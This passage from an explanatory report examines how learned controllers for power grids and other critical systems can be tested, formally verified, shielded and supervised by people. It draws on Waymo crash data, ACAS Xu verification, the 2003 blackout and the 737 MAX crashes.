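| KataGo's rings and Stockfish's fortresses | Yes, in principle: everything needed is on the board | Searching for weaknesses, and a reason to fix rare ones |
| Different patients or new market rules | Partly: a better model may adapt faster, but it can't know everything about a change missing from its records | Local and recent data |
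| An objective that ignores blackouts | No: a better optimiser may find even more savings that raise the risk | A price for blackouts or a limit on their probability |
| A missing blood count | Partly: other signs may help, but they may not replace the test | Earlier tests, or a way to work without them |
| False measurements | Sometimes: a better model may notice that readings disagree | Independent instruments |

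KataGo's weakness has been hard to fix in practice. Amateurs can learn to recognise a dangerous ring, but none of the three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested made networks do so reliably. Even when a fix works, it can be hard to tell what made the difference. Epic's second model uses a different method and definition of sepsis from the first, and is trained on data from each hospital. It is clearly better, but Wong and colleagues tested it only after local tuning, so we can't tell from their results how much of the improvement came from the model itself.

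## Testing, proof and safety limits on learned controllers

In the last section's example, a grid company could watch its new controller for a year, see savings and no blackout, and still own a controller that made blackouts five times as likely. The length of the clean record it would need follows from a short calculation. If a controller fails with probability p in any hour, independently of the other hours, the chance of n hours without a failure is

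(1 − p)ⁿ ≈ e^(−np)

If a controller fails at a constant rate of p per hour, the probability that it runs for n hours without failing is about e^(-np), which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n hours without a failure, engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n per hour.

| Failure rate to rule out | Clean hours needed | Time for one system |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 4 months |
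| 1 in a million hours (Tegmark's figure for jet engines) | 3 million | 342 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342,000 years |

By the same rule, the grid company would need 150,000 days without a blackout, or 411 years, to show that the daily chance of one is below 1 in 50,000.

The last row of the table is a real requirement in civil aviation, which allows fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini find this limit reasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993). Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

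Nobody can confirm a very low failure rate by testing. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers running a single copy would wait over a million years, on average, to see it fail once. With 10,000 copies running at once, they would wait 114 years.

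Fixing faults as they appear doesn't help enough, because the common ones appear first and the rest take longer and longer to find. In Littlewood and Strigini's test data from a command and control system, increasing testing nearly 12-fold lengthened the average time between failures less than fourfold. A fix can also introduce a new fault, so engineers have to retest the system before they can trust it. Retraining a controller is a particularly drastic fix because it can change every parameter.

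### Testing in simulation

Butler and Finelli found one exception, which they set aside because it didn't apply to aircraft. Enough testing becomes feasible if a system makes decisions slowly and a computer can test each one quickly, as is the case for many grid controllers. A controller that acts every five minutes makes 36 billion decisions in 3 billion hours. If a simulator needs a tenth of a second for each, 1,000 computers could test them all in about six weeks.

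Those six weeks would establish how often the controller fails in the simulator. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) look back at their earlier paper and accept that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests feasible. They say the doubt then shifts to other questions, such as whether the test equipment is trustworthy and whether the program that marks each answer right or wrong is correct. If the simulator leaves out one kind of fault, none of the 36 billion decisions will test the controller against it.

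Strigini (2025), in *Undependable dependability claims, and the regulators' plight*, observes that intensive and expensive analyses are often wrong when they conclude that accidents are improbable enough to permit operation. Infrastructure operators may have to admit that they are accepting a risk nobody has measured, or start with a system whose failures they can tolerate.

### Driverless cars have enough trials

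Driverless cars are the main safety-critical learned system for which real-world statistics have become informative. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, reports that its cars drove 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. They had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. The 95% reduction corresponds to about three crashes instead of about 58.

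Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers takes care, because Waymo has to report even minor contact to the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, while people often don't report crashes at all. The company therefore focuses on crashes with injuries or airbag deployments, and raises the human injury rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that NHTSA estimates are not reported to the police. It takes human crash rates from the same counties, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It can't adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more common late at night.

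*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), a study by the insurer-funded Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, covers about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. The institute's researchers read the crash reports and counted only crashes that a person would normally have reported to the police, which left 64. That was 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had, and injury crashes were 81% less frequent. The advantage was much smaller in San Francisco (35%), and in Austin the crash rate was 4% higher than for people, though on a small sample.

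The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) points out that driverless cars often travel empty, so fewer people can be injured in a crash. Waymo replies that airbags inflate whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes with airbag deployments are also down by 82%. This answers most of the objection and, together with the IIHS count, is strong evidence that the cars crash less than human drivers do on the city streets where they operate.

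Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to compare deaths. By the 3/n rule, 271.3 million miles with no fatal crash would only show that the fatal crash rate is below about 1.1 per 100 million miles, which is roughly the US average for all roads.

A good average can also hide a specific fault. In Waymo's figures, injury crashes at intersections are down by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes are down by only 48%. More worryingly, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), cars that had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights sometimes set off again before the lights were off. Waymo said it had updated every affected car by November 2025. But Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after that, and NHTSA is now investigating whether the fix was adequate.

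Grid operators can't copy this method. At an average of 20 miles an hour, Waymo's cars have driven for about 13.6 million hours. A single controller on a national grid would need 1,550 years to accumulate as many hours. A grid operator also can't learn from a hundred blackouts the way a car company can learn from a hundred small accidents, because cars crash only one or two at a time.

### Proving what a collision-avoidance network will do

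Formal verification proves mathematically that a system meets a requirement for every input in a given range. The best-known example for a neural network comes from aviation.

ACAS X is a family of collision-avoidance systems that the US Federal Aviation Administration developed to succeed the one on today's airliners. When another aircraft comes too close, it tells the pilot to climb or descend. Its developers didn't write rules for when to give which advice. They wrote a model of how aircraft move and a list of costs, very high for a near collision and low for an unnecessary alert. A computer then calculated the best advice for each situation by dynamic programming, which starts at the end of an encounter and works backwards:

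V(s) = the smallest value, over all possible advice a, of c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here s is a situation, described by details such as the aircraft's relative height, their speeds and the last advice given. The immediate cost of advice a is c, and P is the chance that the situation one second later will be s′. V(s) is the lowest expected cost from s onward. When the aircraft are closest, V is the cost of a near collision if there is one, and zero otherwise. From that the computer can calculate V for one second earlier, then two seconds, and so on. The method resembles minimax in chess, with chance in place of an opponent.

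Suppose the system assigns a penalty of 10,000 to a near collision and 10 to an alert. If staying silent leaves a 1% chance of a near collision, the expected penalty is 100. Advice to climb that cuts the chance to 0.1% has an expected penalty of 20, 10 for the remaining risk and 10 for the alert, so the system gives it. When the aircraft are farther apart, staying silent may carry a risk of only 0.05%, because there is still time to warn the pilot later. The expected penalty for silence is then 5, less than the penalty for the alert alone, so the system waits.

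In ACAS Xu, the version for drones, the resulting table took up more than 2 gigabytes, a lot for an aircraft's certified computers. Researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table, and these needed only about 3 megabytes. Each network takes in five numbers describing the positions and speeds of the two aircraft and scores five options: no alert, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. But the imitation isn't exact, so checking the table is no longer enough. A network might give dangerous advice somewhere between the points engineers tested.

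*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a program that could check such networks. They consist of weighted sums and simple units called ReLUs, which replace any negative number with zero. A network with two ReLUs is small enough to check by hand. Suppose it decides how many megawatts to take off a power line carrying x:

cut = max(0, x − 90) − max(0, x − 110)

Engineers want proof that any flow from 100 to 120 MW comes down to 100 MW or less.

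- If x is between 100 and 110, the second ReLU gives zero. The cut is x − 90, which leaves 90 MW.
- If x is between 110 and 120, both ReLUs are active. The cut is 20 MW, which leaves x − 20, or at most 100 MW.

The proof covers every flow in the range with two cases, which no number of tests could do. It doesn't extend to 125 MW, where the line would still carry 105 MW.

Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so each one added can double the number of cases. An ACAS Xu network has 300 ReLUs, which allows about 10⁹⁰ combinations. *Toward Scalable Verification for Safety-Critical Deep Networks* (2018) identifies this growth as a major obstacle. Reluplex avoids most of it by splitting a ReLU into two cases only when necessary. It first solves the weighted sums, temporarily allowing some ReLUs' outputs to be inconsistent with their inputs, then repairs these ReLUs one at a time. *DeepSafe* (2017)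 explains that Reluplex can often disregard many of the ReLUs altogether. In the example above, x is always over 90, so the first ReLU never needs splitting.

Reluplex proved, among other requirements, that the networks it checked never choose "no alert" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, within a stated range of distances and speeds. It also found inputs for which some requirements failed.

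Its networks were ten times as large as those earlier tools could handle, but still tiny. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) applies the approach to convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition. Other verifiers can now handle some networks with millions of parameters, though usually for modest requirements, such as showing that a slight change to one picture won't change the answer. Language models with billions of parameters are still far too large to verify.

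### Why a proof about a grid is harder

The ACAS Xu requirements concern only the neural network's advice. "No line will overload" is a requirement on the controller and the grid together, so a proof has to include the grid's physics. Exact analysis of that physics quickly gets hard as grids grow. In *Reinforcement Learning for Power-Flow Network Analysis*, Ergür, Lindberg and Miller (2026) discuss finding every possible operating point of a grid, which matters for judging its stability. The largest realistic network for which anyone has provably found them all has 20 nodes, while ISO New England's model has about 21,000 connection points. A complete proof for a national grid is a long way off, though a verifier might not need every operating point, and engineers can often prove something weaker with cautious approximations.

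A proof also needs a precisely written requirement. Go players can see at a glance that KataGo's ring of stones is in danger, but it would be difficult to define "a ring in danger" in a way that covers every variation. A power-line limit such as "keep this line under 100 MW" is much easier to define.

Littlewood and Strigini add that a proof applies to a formal description of a system, and the real system may differ. Bridge builders deal with this by making everything stronger than the calculations require. Software has no obvious equivalent, because it tends to fail on particular combinations of events rather than under measurable excess stress. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini complained that nobody collected evidence on how often a "proved" property turned out to be false.

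### Safety shields

A safety shield avoids the need to prove anything about the learned controller in advance, because it checks each action just before it happens. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, tested one in Grid2Op, the simulator from the L2RPN competitions:

1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as disconnecting a line.
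2. The shield simulates the grid one step ahead with that action in place.
3. It compares the predicted loading of every line with a limit of 0.98, just under full capacity.
4. If every line passes, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the shield vetoes it, and the controller does nothing for that step.

Malik also describes a more ambitious shield that would search for the permitted action closest to the one proposed. He tested a two-level controller, in which a learned upper level chooses a general goal for the grid's layout and a lower level carries it out.

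| Test | Controller | Steps survived, out of 200 | Highest line loading | Vetoes per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal conditions, small grid | Unshielded | 164 | 0.92 | none |
| | Shielded | 188 | 0.89 | not reported |
| Forced line outage, small grid | Unshielded | 50 | 1.21 | none |
| | Shielded | 158 | 1.14 | 24 |
| | Two-level and shielded | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid not used in training | Unshielded | 200 | 0.88 | none |
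| | Shielded | 200 | 0.91 | 19 |
| | Two-level, unshielded | 200 | 0.98 | none |
| | Two-level and shielded | 200 | 0.87 | 12 |

The shield made the biggest difference after a line outage, when it more than tripled survival. But the results don't support Malik's claim that the shield enforces safety whatever the quality of the learned controller. Lines still reached 114% of their capacity with the shield in place. The controllers could only do nothing or disconnect a line, so a veto left the grid as it was, including any line the outage had already overloaded.

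The two-level controller did much better with the same shield, which hardly ever intervened, so most of its advantage must have come from proposing better actions. On the large unfamiliar grid, every controller lasted all 200 steps, including the plain unshielded one. That test was evidently too easy to show whether shields help a controller cope with a new grid.

The samples are also small. Malik used 30 runs for normal conditions, 20 for outages and five wherever he doesn't state a different number. By the 3/n rule, 20 successes out of 20 could still mean a failure rate of up to about 15%. At five minutes a step, each run covers less than 17 hours, whereas Marchesini and colleagues tested controllers for one or four weeks.

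The shield has a more basic weakness, which is that it simulates only one step ahead and checks only present loadings. In the three-node example, it would approve opening line A–C because the town's one remaining line would carry 90 MW, below its 100 MW limit. To catch the problem, it would have to simulate the loss of each line in turn after every proposed action. On a grid with 3,400 branches, at a hundredth of a second each, that takes 34 seconds. A controller that acts every five minutes has time for this, so there is little reason to omit the check.

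### Handing over to a simpler controller

A shield corrects single actions, whereas run-time assurance hands control to a simple, trusted controller whenever the learned one brings the system close to an unsafe state. A monitor has to make the switch early enough for the simple controller to keep the system safe.

Suppose a relay disconnects a line after five minutes above 100 MW, and the trusted controller can reduce the flow by 4 MW a minute. The controller can then recover from 120 MW at most. If the monitor needs a minute to detect the overload and hand over control, it has to react at 116 MW or below. The method is attractive because engineers can check this arithmetic without knowing how the learned controller works.

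In theory, run-time assurance also makes testing far easier. Suppose the learned controller gets into trouble once in 1,000 hours, and the trusted one fails to recover once in 1,000 handovers. If the two failure rates are independent, the whole system fails once in a million hours. Showing that directly would take 342 years of running without a failure. Showing the two rates separately takes about 3,000 hours and 3,000 handovers. Real handovers would be too rare, so engineers would have to simulate most of them.

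The two halves rarely fail independently. Littlewood and Strigini discuss experiments in which separate teams wrote programs for the same task. Combining the programs improved reliability, but by much less than if their failures had been independent, partly because some inputs are hard for everyone. A storm that makes a learned grid controller fail is also likely to be hard for a simple one. If the trusted controller fails in one in ten storms, and storms cause most of the handovers, the whole system fails about once in 10,000 hours instead of once in a million hours.

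The switching point is also a compromise. If the monitor switches early, the trusted controller has plenty of room to recover, but it will run the system much of the time, and the company loses the savings it bought the learned controller for.

### Running silently, advising, then acting

Engineers can also limit the harm from unknown faults by giving a controller authority in stages. At first it runs on live data, but nobody acts on its output. Next it advises operators. Then it acts by itself, ideally on a small part of the system or within narrow limits before engineers extend its authority.

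Silent running is a good test of a forecast. A hospital could run a sepsis model this way for a few months and find the right alert threshold for its own patients. Silent running is a weaker test of a controller, because engineers can see what it would have done and whether its inputs arrive on time, but not how the grid or the market would have responded. The advisory stage shows some of that response, provided that people follow the advice. At Swissgrid they mostly didn't at first, so the company learned less from that stage than it could have.

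Google's data centres are an early example of a learned system moving from advice to direct control. In 2016 a system from DeepMind recommended settings for the cooling equipment, and operators applied them. Operators found this laborious, and in 2018 the company announced that the system was controlling the cooling directly. Every five minutes it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how different settings would affect energy use, and chose the settings that would use the least energy within its safety limits.

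DeepMind applied the precautions described in this section to its system. The system discarded actions when its predictions of their effects were too uncertain. The data centre's own control system checked each instruction again against the operators' limits. If communication failed or a limit was broken, control passed to the ordinary rules, and operators could take over at any time. The developers also kept the system within a narrower range of settings than the equipment allowed, which reduced the savings somewhat. Energy savings still grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months as the system collected more data.

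Errors in cooling are relatively easy to recover from, since a building warms up slowly and the ordinary rules can usually keep it cool. But the sequence also works for other systems, and it can be reversed when a problem appears. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a fix after finding that its cars might enter closed freeway construction zones and keep driving at speed, according to a 2026 recall notice from NHTSA. Updates also need to be released in stages, because otherwise a bad file can spread as fast as Cloudflare's did.

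### What a shield cannot do

A shield needs accurate information about the system. If it reads the same stuck meter as the controller, it will allow the same overload. If it uses the simulator that the controller trained in, it will share that simulator's errors. Engineers can reduce these shared errors by building the shield's simulator independently.

A shield also needs time to run. Five minutes is enough for thousands of grid simulations, but a trading program that reacts in microseconds has time only for simple pre-trade limits, which don't account for how other traders will respond.

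Finally, a safe action has to exist. In a market one nearly always does, because an exchange can halt trading, as Stop Logic did for five seconds in 2010. A router can usually keep its last working routes. A grid cannot be paused, so its controller can run out of safe actions. Looking several steps ahead helps to avoid this, and Malik recommends it for future shields. But a storm can take out three lines at once and leave only bad options, such as cutting power to one district now or risking a citywide blackout in ten minutes. A shield that can only approve or veto actions cannot help then. Its designers must have ranked the bad options beforehand or left enough time for an operator to choose.

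## Human supervision of fast automated systems

An operator who has ten minutes to choose between two bad options has to notice the problem, understand it, decide what to do and carry out the decision. Supervision works only if

notice + understand + decide + act < time until the damage is done

Suppose an overloaded power line will disconnect in five minutes. An alarm gets the operator's attention in 10 seconds. She needs two minutes to work out what caused the overload, one minute to choose a switching action and 90 seconds to arrange it by telephone. That takes 4 minutes 40 seconds in total, which leaves a margin of only 20 seconds, so she would be too late if the alarm were delayed by half a minute.

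Real times vary enormously. The figures below come from very different settings, so they give only a rough idea of each stage.

| Stage | Example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Grid operators in Ohio reporting in 2003 that their alarms had failed | 88 minutes |
| Notice and react | An airline captain countering an unexpected nose-down movement in 2019 | About 12 seconds after it began |
| Notice and understand | AWS engineers identifying the problem in October 2025 | 50 minutes |
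| Decide | Software searching for options in a proposed tool for grid emergencies | Under 5 minutes |
| Act | AWS engineers restoring the address records once they knew the problem | 1 hour 47 minutes |

Given these times, people cannot supervise each action in high-speed trading or each switch a router makes to a backup path. When traffic engineering recalculates routes every five minutes, operators have time for a quick look, but not for an investigation like the one at AWS. Grid operators have time to review a plan for lines expected to be overloaded the next day, but not each adjustment of the fast reserves.

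### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London who studied the control of industrial plants, explained in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) why people who supervise automated systems are often badly prepared for the job. She argued that designers automate whatever they can and leave the rest to operators. The operator then watches the machine and takes over when something goes wrong, so he or she has to handle the hardest cases with almost no practice.

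An experienced operator changes a plant's output with a few smooth adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and corrects, making the output swing back and forth. Because physical skills fade without use, an expert who has spent years watching a screen may overshoot like a beginner when taking over. They then can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the original fault or from their own correction.

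Knowledge fades too, and people acquire it mainly by using it. Bainbridge reported a concern that the first automated plants relied on former manual operators, whose skills later generations would not have. Swissgrid's operators, who bought balancing power by hand for decades, are such a first generation.

Even a skilled operator needs to know the current state of the process. In manually run plants, operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing. An operator who has only been monitoring an automated process lacks much of this knowledge and has no time to acquire it in an emergency.

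Laboratory studies of vigilance found that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention on a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Operators therefore have to rely on alarms, but someone must still notice when the alarms fail. Bainbridge observed that requiring operators to keep a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

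A company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than the operator, then asks the operator to judge those decisions. A supervisor can catch some mistakes without being better on average, so Bainbridge went a little too far in calling this task impossible. For example, ordinary Go players can see the danger to a ring of stones that KataGo, a superhuman Go program, fails to protect. But a supervisor who sees a strange action from a superhuman controller has to work out whether it is a blunder or a good idea that no person would have had.

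Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or practise on a simulator. Nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Operators of the most successful automated systems may need the most training, because they rarely intervene. A company should subtract the cost of this training when it calculates its savings from automation.

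### Relying too much, or too little

Bainbridge gave no figures for how fast operators' skills fade. Comparing experts with beginners shows that practice matters, but to measure skill loss, researchers would have to test the same operators before automation and again months or years later.

Over-reliance, which means accepting a system's output when it is wrong, is difficult to measure when errors are rare. Suppose a tool gives ten recommendations a shift and one in 1,000 is wrong. An operator will see a wrong one about once in 100 shifts. A trial lasting a few days would probably contain none, so researchers have to insert wrong recommendations on purpose, after operators have had time to get used to good ones.

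Some evidence points to the opposite problem. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study in which computer help made overall performance worse, because operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their work. More recently, the European project MAHALO tested a machine-learning system that detects and resolves conflicts between aircraft. *Learning for Air Traffic Management* describes two field studies with 35 working controllers. The controllers were open to using the system but reluctant to act on its proposals without inspecting them first, according to *Finding automation’s place within air traffic control systems*, an article from CORDIS, the EU's research database. This caution is healthy in a trial, but it is weaker evidence of what the same controllers would do on a busy shift after a year of good proposals.

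### The failed alarms of 2003

On 14 August 2003, a blackout hit an area of the United States and Canada with about 50 million people. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) traces the start of the blackout to FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility.

1. At 2:14 pm FirstEnergy's alarm software stalled. The control room still received valid measurements, but nothing told the operators that the alarms had stopped.
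2. At 2:27 a major line touched a tree and briefly disconnected. A neighbouring utility noticed and called, but the FirstEnergy operator dismissed the information, which didn't match what his own tools showed.
3. At 2:41 the main alarm server failed. The stalled program moved automatically to a backup server, which failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff received automatic pages but didn't tell the control room.
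4. By 3:08 they had restarted the main server, and its self-checks found everything running. The alarms were still frozen, and the staff didn't ask the operators whether they worked.
5. Between 3:05 and 3:41 three major lines failed after touching overgrown trees. None was above its emergency limit, but each failure pushed more power onto the remaining lines.
6. At 3:42 an operator told the computer staff about the alarms. They discussed a full restart but decided against it, partly because it would have left the operators with even fewer working tools while the grid was in a precarious state.
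7. Just before 4:06 another major line disconnected, and the failures spread. By 4:12 parts of the north-eastern grid had split into separate islands.

The operators had about an hour between the first of the three line failures and the final cascade, enough time to act if they had noticed the failures. The cascade itself took about six minutes. Paper charts in the control room had also been drawing flat lines while the servers were down, and the Task Force found no sign that anyone noticed.

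*August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), by NERC, the organisation responsible for the reliability of North American grids, partly blames FirstEnergy's operators for failing to recognise the problem when no new alarms arrived for over 90 minutes. But people are bad at noticing that alarms have stopped, and a computer could have done it for them. If alarms arrive at random, on average once every five minutes, the chance of none for half an hour is e⁻⁶, or about 0.25%. A test signal every minute would be simpler and more reliable. The US-Canada task force that investigated the blackout points out that an alarm system can warn of its own failure, but FirstEnergy's had no such warning.

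Machine learning played no part in the failure, but someone supervising a learned controller would depend on the same kinds of screens and alarms. The controller could also make a fault harder to see. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can compensate for a growing problem, hiding it until it is beyond control. A supervisor therefore needs to see how much the controller is compensating, as well as whether the voltages and flows look normal.

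### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing all 157. On both flights a faulty sensor activated MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down when the wings met the air at too steep an angle. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but a high reading from one was enough to activate MCAS.

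*Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), by the US accident investigator NTSB, describes the Lion Air flight. The left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. MCAS moved the nose down for 10 seconds, and the crew reversed the movement with switches on the control wheel. About five seconds after they stopped, MCAS moved the nose down again. Later in the flight it did so more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew didn't fully counter the last few movements.

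The Ethiopian captain responded about 12 seconds after the first nose-down movement began, but only partly reversed it. After a second movement, the crew appear to have used the cutout switches that disconnect the motor, as the procedure required. The aircraft was still out of balance, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. Flight data suggest that the motor was reconnected about half a minute before the crash, and MCAS made a final nose-down movement.

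Boeing had assumed, in line with official guidance, that pilots would recognise such a movement of the tail surface and respond immediately. It tested this in a simulator by moving the surface as MCAS would, but didn't simulate the faulty sensor. On the real flights, the false reading also set off a vibrating control column, which warns of a stall, and warnings about airspeed and altitude. Boeing hadn't tested how pilots would respond to all of this at once. The record of a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives lists a slide titled "10 seconds catastrophic", which was based on a Boeing document about MCAS.

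Good pilots could handle the fault. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, which had the same sensor error, another captain used the cutout switches to turn off the motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned, so he switched it off again for the rest of the flight. But he worked this out only after several automatic movements, which was also slower than Boeing had assumed.

The most important lesson for learned controllers is that one fault can affect both the controller and its supervisor. The bad sensor caused the wrong action and filled the cockpit with confusing warnings. On a grid, a stuck meter could mislead the controller and the operator's screen in the same way. A supervisor needs some information that doesn't come from the controller's inputs. Comparing the two angle sensors would have shown that they disagreed, though not which one was wrong.

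Engineers have to test their assumptions about operators as carefully as they test the software, in trials that include every warning a fault would trigger. With a learned controller, they would have to search in simulation for its worst responses to a failed sensor, then test whether operators can cope with them.

### AI4REALNET and AINETUS

The EU-funded project AI4REALNET (October 2023 to March 2027) is developing AI systems to work with operators of power grids, railways and air traffic. Its grid assistant, AINETUS, is its main attempt to put these ideas into usable software. *AINETUS*, a presentation by the project's coordinator, Bessa, describes learned agents that recommend actions, a screen where operators can adopt them, and a function meant to predict when an agent will fail. Enlit World's *AI-powered grid assistant goes open source* lists two uses for the assistant, one of which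 involves alerting the operator when limited data prevent full autonomy. Such warnings would help operators notice problems, provided that the warnings don't fail silently, as FirstEnergy's alarms did.

The project has published some results with grid operators, but they concern GridOptions, the recommendation tool in the control room of the Dutch-German grid operator TenneT. *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool* (Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues, 2025) describes a test with all eight of the tool's users, who are senior operators. Each worked through 11 small tasks, such as finding overloaded lines and comparing plans to relieve them. Nobody failed a task, though two operators had questions about the final tasks only and two others asked for help more often. The remaining four needed no help.

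| Measure | Operators | Score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 8 | 90 |
| Trust and acceptance | 8 | 69.2 |
| Usability | 3 | 91.7 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 3 | 0 |

These scores show that operators can use the tool, but not whether it improves their decisions. The researchers didn't compare the operators' work with and without the tool, and the tool never gave poor advice during the test. They also chose two of the three operators for the second part because those two had done well in the first. A workload of zero in a calm session is little evidence of the workload under stress, and the researchers suggest that a more stressful situation might give different results.

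Koster, Viebahn and Niforatos (2026), in *Designing for Human-AI Teaming in Power System Control Room Decision Support*, listened to TenneT's operators think aloud during two sessions, then designed a more interactive version of the decision-support software. In an emergency, the operator would tell the software which region to examine and to finish in under five minutes, then choose among its results. When hours are available, the operator would use the software to refine a plan over several rounds. The design's effects have not yet been measured.

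For railways and air traffic, AI4REALNET has published test plans but no measured effects on operators. By September 2025 it had defined 62 indicators and 12 test scenarios across its three sectors, according to CORDIS's *AI for REAL-world NETwork operation*. The project's *Evaluation and test protocols* says the results will come from two validation campaigns. CORDIS lists this protocol among the project's outputs but lists no campaign results, so it is still unclear how much AINETUS helps operators.

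The project's grid competition doesn't answer that question either, because it tests software without operators. *A Rollout-Based Approach to Real-Time Topology and Dispatch Control* (2026) describes an entry that ranked in the top five and simulated possible actions on a grid with 118 connection points. Its developers tried adding learned components, but none measurably improved it.

### Four ways to supervise

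| Arrangement | What a person can catch | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|
| Approving each action | A bad action before it happens, if the person can recognise it | When actions arrive faster than the person can review them, often within minutes of one another |
| Veto within a time limit | An action that is obviously wrong | When the limit is too short to understand the action, or the person is busy |
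| Monitoring results | Repeated mistakes and gradual decline | When one action can cause a disaster, or losses build up within minutes |
| Setting limits in advance | Any action outside the limits | At no particular speed if a computer enforces the limits, but they miss dangers that nobody foresaw |

Requiring a person to approve each decision suits slow decisions. In Germany, train dispatchers at the rail network company DB InfraGO accept or reject an AI system's recommendations, according to Railway Gazette International's *DB InfraGO embraces artifical intelligence to support train dispatchers*. Suppose, however, that a reviewer needs three minutes per recommendation and 30 arrive every hour. She can review 20 properly, so either the other ten wait or she starts approving without thinking. If recommendations instead took effect unless she vetoed them, those ten would go ahead unexamined.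 Bainbridge pointed out that if an operator must check a computer's decisions in detail, the computer has to use methods, and work at a speed, that the operator can follow. This can mean giving up some of the performance that made the computer attractive.

People who monitor a system's results catch problems that they would miss by checking each action separately, such as a forecast that has become less accurate since a rule change. The damage depends on how long people take to respond. Knight Capital lost about $10 million a minute, so ten minutes of confusion cost about $100 million, even though a kill switch would have worked instantly.

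Limits set in advance are the only one of the four that can work in microseconds, because people do their thinking beforehand, but they also know less then. Koster and colleagues found that TenneT's operators have the most time a day ahead, when the weather is most uncertain, and the least time when they know what has happened. Their design partly addresses this by letting operators adopt a plan in stages and having the software alert them when the plan stops working.

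A grid company might combine these arrangements by requiring approval for line switching planned hours ahead, monitoring its automatic purchases of balancing power, and applying fixed limits to both. The choice among them should depend on how quickly a mistake does harm and whether anyone can reverse it. Bainbridge thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, whatever it cost, for failures that develop within a few seconds. She concluded that engineers shouldn't build the plant if they couldn't provide such a response and the consequences of failure were unacceptable.

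### People fail too

It would be unfair to reject automation because its supervisors make mistakes, since people also make mistakes when they do the whole job themselves. The useful comparison is between the whole system with the automation and the whole system without it:

uncaught mistakes = decisions × error rate × (1 − share caught)

Suppose operators make 100,000 decisions a year and get one in 1,000 seriously wrong. Their colleagues catch 90% of these 100 mistakes, which leaves 10. A new controller gets only one decision in 5,000 seriously wrong, or 20 a year. If supervisors catch 80% of those, 4 remain. If they catch only 20% because they have lost their skills or stopped paying attention, 16 remain, which is more than before even though the controller makes a fifth as many mistakes as the operators did. The new system leaves fewer uncaught mistakes than the old one only if supervisors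 catch more than half of the controller's mistakes.

The calculation treats all mistakes as equally harmful. A full comparison would also count the periods when the controller is down and people who are out of practice have to do its job.

Researchers have begun to test air traffic controllers and software working together. *AI opens up new possibilities for air traffic control and the cockpit*, from Germany's aerospace research centre DLR, reports simulations in which human and digital controllers shared the work and handled up to 25% more traffic than the current maximum for their sector. *Real-time validation of an AI-based solution for tactical air traffic complexity prediction* (2026) found that an AI system's proposals reduced controllers' workload and increased capacity and safety. These results are encouraging for normal operation, but the extra traffic could become a problem if the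 software failed, because the human controllers would have more aircraft to manage than they do now.

Britain's air traffic service NATS has helped to develop a stricter test. *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control* (Carvell, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) assesses AI agents with the same regulator-certified simulator curriculum that trainee controllers have to pass, so people and software are measured on a common scale. Expert instructors take part in the evaluation. To compare whole systems, they could assess controllers working alone, controllers working with the AI, and controllers who must take over from it without warning after months of relying on it.

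## Failures that spread between systems and sectors

Testing a controller together with its supervisors can show whether one control room is safe, but a grid or a market contains hundreds of automatic systems run by different companies. Each system changes the conditions in which the others operate, so they can fail together even if each one passes its own tests.

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow described two conditions that make such failures likely. Complex interaction means that parts affect one another in ways their designers didn't plan and operators can't quickly understand. Tight coupling means that a change in one part reaches the others fast, with little slack and no time to try something else. A university has complex interactions but is loosely coupled, because a problem in one department can usually wait a few days. A row of dominoes is tightly coupled,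 but its interactions are simple enough for anyone to predict. Perrow thought that people should expect serious accidents in systems that meet both conditions.

| Sector | Complex interaction | Tight coupling |
|---|---|---|
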